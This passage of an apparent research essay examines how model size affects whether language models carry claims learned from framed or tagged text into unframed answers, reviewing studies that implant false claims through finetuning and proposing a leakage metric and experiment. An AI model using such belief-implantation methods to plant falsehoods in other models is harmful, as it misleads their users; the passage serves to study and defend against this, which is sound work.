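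u = πλ,

where π is the share of examples that come from the feature's task and λ is how much of that task the feature explains. They prove that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility. A narrow network therefore spends its width on common tasks and neglects rare ones, even though it could learn any of them alone.

A similar rule may apply to frames. If keeping framed and unframed answers apart saves 2 nats in one document out of 100,000, the utility of the separation is 0.00002. A small model that keeps only features worth at least 0.0001 would leave it out, while a larger model with a cut-off of 0.00001 would include it. With no contrast documents, the separation saves nothing, so its utility is zero and a model of any width would leave it out.

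Wide networks also remembered rare tasks for longer. When Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for 1,280 steps at a time and then brought it back in a burst, narrow networks learned a little from each burst and forgot it before the next, while wide networks kept more and built on it. The researchers think this happens because a wide network has room to learn the common tasks well, after which those tasks produce only weak updates and overwrite less of what the network learned about the rare task.

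The same pattern appeared in OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text mixed with new tasks. Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex. The gradients of different tasks also interfered less in the larger models.

This is good evidence that larger models can learn more from rare contrast documents. It is weaker evidence that they leak less, because a framed text and an unframed question about the same subject are not separate tasks. A model that learns a fact in one wording should be able to use it in another, which requires the gradients to overlap. To leak less, a larger model would have to reduce the overlap between framed and unframed text while keeping the overlap between different wordings of the same fact.

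### Learning from fewer exposures

Larger models learn text from fewer repetitions. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports that substantial verbatim recall took about 64 exposures for a model with 1 billion parameters, 32 for 3 billion and 16 for 8 billion. It extrapolates to two or three exposures for 70 billion, though a power law through those figures would give about four. These figures are for verbatim recall, which is a different test from answering a question.

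A better grasp of language can't be the whole reason larger models need fewer presentations to memorize something. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits, and larger models again needed fewer presentations. The models also got better at memorizing with practice. When the researchers replaced all the strings partway through training, accuracy fell to chance but then rose faster than it had the first time. After the switch, their largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, learned some strings from a single presentation.

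Part of this speed came from attention, which learned to give the feed-forward layers a clearer signal of which string the model was reading. The clearer the signal, the better a model learned new strings. Clearer signals would also mean less overlap between keys, so faster learning and lower leakage may have a common cause. But in a random string the earlier bits are the only clue to the next one, whereas a model can often predict a claim from its subject without using the marker.

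To measure what a model gains from each exposure, an older experiment by Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, continued the training of partly trained OLMo models with passages about invented entities added to the usual text. The log-probability of facts from a passage jumped each time the passage appeared, then declined as the model trained on other text. The jumps were larger in a model with 7 billion parameters than in one with 1 billion, even at the same initial learning rate, but they were no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens of training than after 170 billion. In the experiment with random strings, by contrast, both size and practice helped.

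The gains faded roughly with the logarithm of the number of later training steps, and tended to fade faster after exact copies of a passage than after paraphrases. Chang and colleagues infer that a model never learns a fact that recurs too rarely for the gains to build up. A false claim may therefore also persist because the hoax recurs often enough for a small model to learn it, while the correction is too rare. A larger model might learn both, in which case size would help even though it also speeds up learning of the hoax.

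Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimated the effects of size and frequency together. They asked models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked them against bibliographic databases. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, they fitted the formula

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S the number of scholarly works on the topic, σ the logistic function, and α, β and γ fitted constants. Size and topic frequency together explained 60% of the variation in quality. S is only a rough stand-in for exposures, because a new paper on a topic often adds facts instead of repeating old ones.

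Smith and colleagues motivate the formula by suggesting that a model recalls a fact when the fact's signal exceeds the interference from other facts, and that this interference falls as models grow. If so, a larger model could repeat more framed claims even if leakage stayed the same. For example, a claim might have a signal of 1 after its marker and 0.3 without it. A smaller model with interference of 0.5 would recall the claim only after the marker, while a larger model with interference of 0.2 would recall it in both cases.

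### Model size in experiments on false claims

Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the claims were egregious, two were subtle and two concerned events before the models' training cutoff. Measured belief in the claims was at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones. On open-ended questions, belief changed little with size because it was already close to its maximum. It rose with size on multiple-choice questions and on a test in which the model compares full descriptions of the true and false situations.

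The GPT-4.1 family, which the researchers trained on synthetic chats, showed the same upward trend. The researchers suggest that larger models generalise better from small amounts of finetuning data. Part of the trend among the open models may come from the method, because it was developed on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the model with the strongest implanted beliefs.

The results of these comparisons support the prediction that larger models learn claims more readily. They don't show how much a disclaimer would have reduced belief at each size, because none of the training texts carried one. The team's tests of disclaimers used only the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so they don't show a trend with size either.

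The experiment with random tags gives some contrary evidence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated it with Pythia models of different sizes. The preference for definitions with the reliable tag became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. The training included answers that contradicted the unreliable source, so size should help here.

The researchers caution that smaller models may lack the knowledge the task requires, such as the fact that Socrates did not live in the UK. Two of their other results fit this explanation. On a harder set of questions about films and books, only the largest GPT-Neo model showed the effect. A transformer with 70 million parameters, trained from scratch, showed it weakly on a task that needed no outside knowledge. So models with fewer than a billion parameters can learn to discount a source.

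Larger models performed better overall, so they may have used both kinds of definition more, with a bigger increase for the reliable kind. A wider gap between the tags therefore doesn't necessarily mean that larger models used the unreliable definitions less.

### More claims under one tag

More varied training data can produce a trend that looks like an effect of model size. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on different numbers of tagged claims, then put new claims in the tag. With the model fixed at 8 billion parameters, the share of answers that used the new claim without citing the tag rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

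Every point used 100 documents per claim, so the total amount of training grew along with the variety. A separate test suggests that variety mattered a good deal. With only 40 claims, raising the number of documents per claim from 1 to 500 increased the same share from 0.21 to 0.32, and most of that increase came by 100 documents. A model may need to see a tag or marker with many subjects to learn what it implies for a new subject. If a developer trains a larger model on more varied data, a change in leakage could come from the data, the size or both.

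Sutradhar and Roger also trained a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 claims, it went along with about 90% of new tagged claims, but at most 20% of the time it did so without citing the prompt. Perhaps larger models keep better track of where a claim came from. But this model also belongs to a newer generation than Qwen3-8B, and the tag was in the prompt when it answered. The researchers leave the effect of size to future work.

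### Measuring leakage at different sizes

A fair test should compare how much of the learned claim carries over to unframed prompts in models that have learned the framed text equally well. Let z_F be the log-odds of the claim over a fixed alternative in a new framed document that stops just before the claim, and z_U the log-odds in the same document with the marker removed. Then

leakage = (z_U after training − z_U before) / (z_F after training − z_F before).

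Researchers should compare this ratio at the same final z_F, for example +4, and report separately how much training each model needed to reach it. Belief rates are a poor substitute because they level off near 0% and 100%.

Larger models also know more before training starts, so they would start from a different point than smaller models on real subjects such as gravity. Invented subjects avoid most of this problem. Each could have two equally plausible answers, and half of the models would learn one and half the other.

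Stopping the larger model early would match z_F, but the model would then have trained on fewer documents. In the linear memory, with a = 0.3 and incidental context of strength 3, leakage is 0.85 after 100 documents and 0.69 after 25. The larger model would therefore seem to use the marker better only because it had trained on less text.

It would be better to train every model on the same documents and adjust the learning rate until they all reach the same z_F. The learning rate may itself affect leakage over a long run, and untagged belief rose at the higher rates in Sutradhar and Roger's sweep, so the test should include several rates.

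The test should also vary the wording of the marker, because a model that always sees the same heading can learn to react to that one string. If the wording varies, the model has to learn what the different versions have in common. Larger models may be better at this, which could be checked by testing them on a wording absent from training.

The most informative experiment would train models of several sizes on framed documents, with and without contrast documents about the same subjects. If leakage falls with size only when contrast documents are included, larger models are better at learning a distinction that lowers the loss. If it also falls without them, larger models have some tendency to store claims with their frames, perhaps from their original training, and premise 2 becomes less accurate as models grow. If leakage stays high at every size, even with plenty of contrast documents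 and long training, the problem is how networks store claims, and a better mix of training data would not be enough to fix it.
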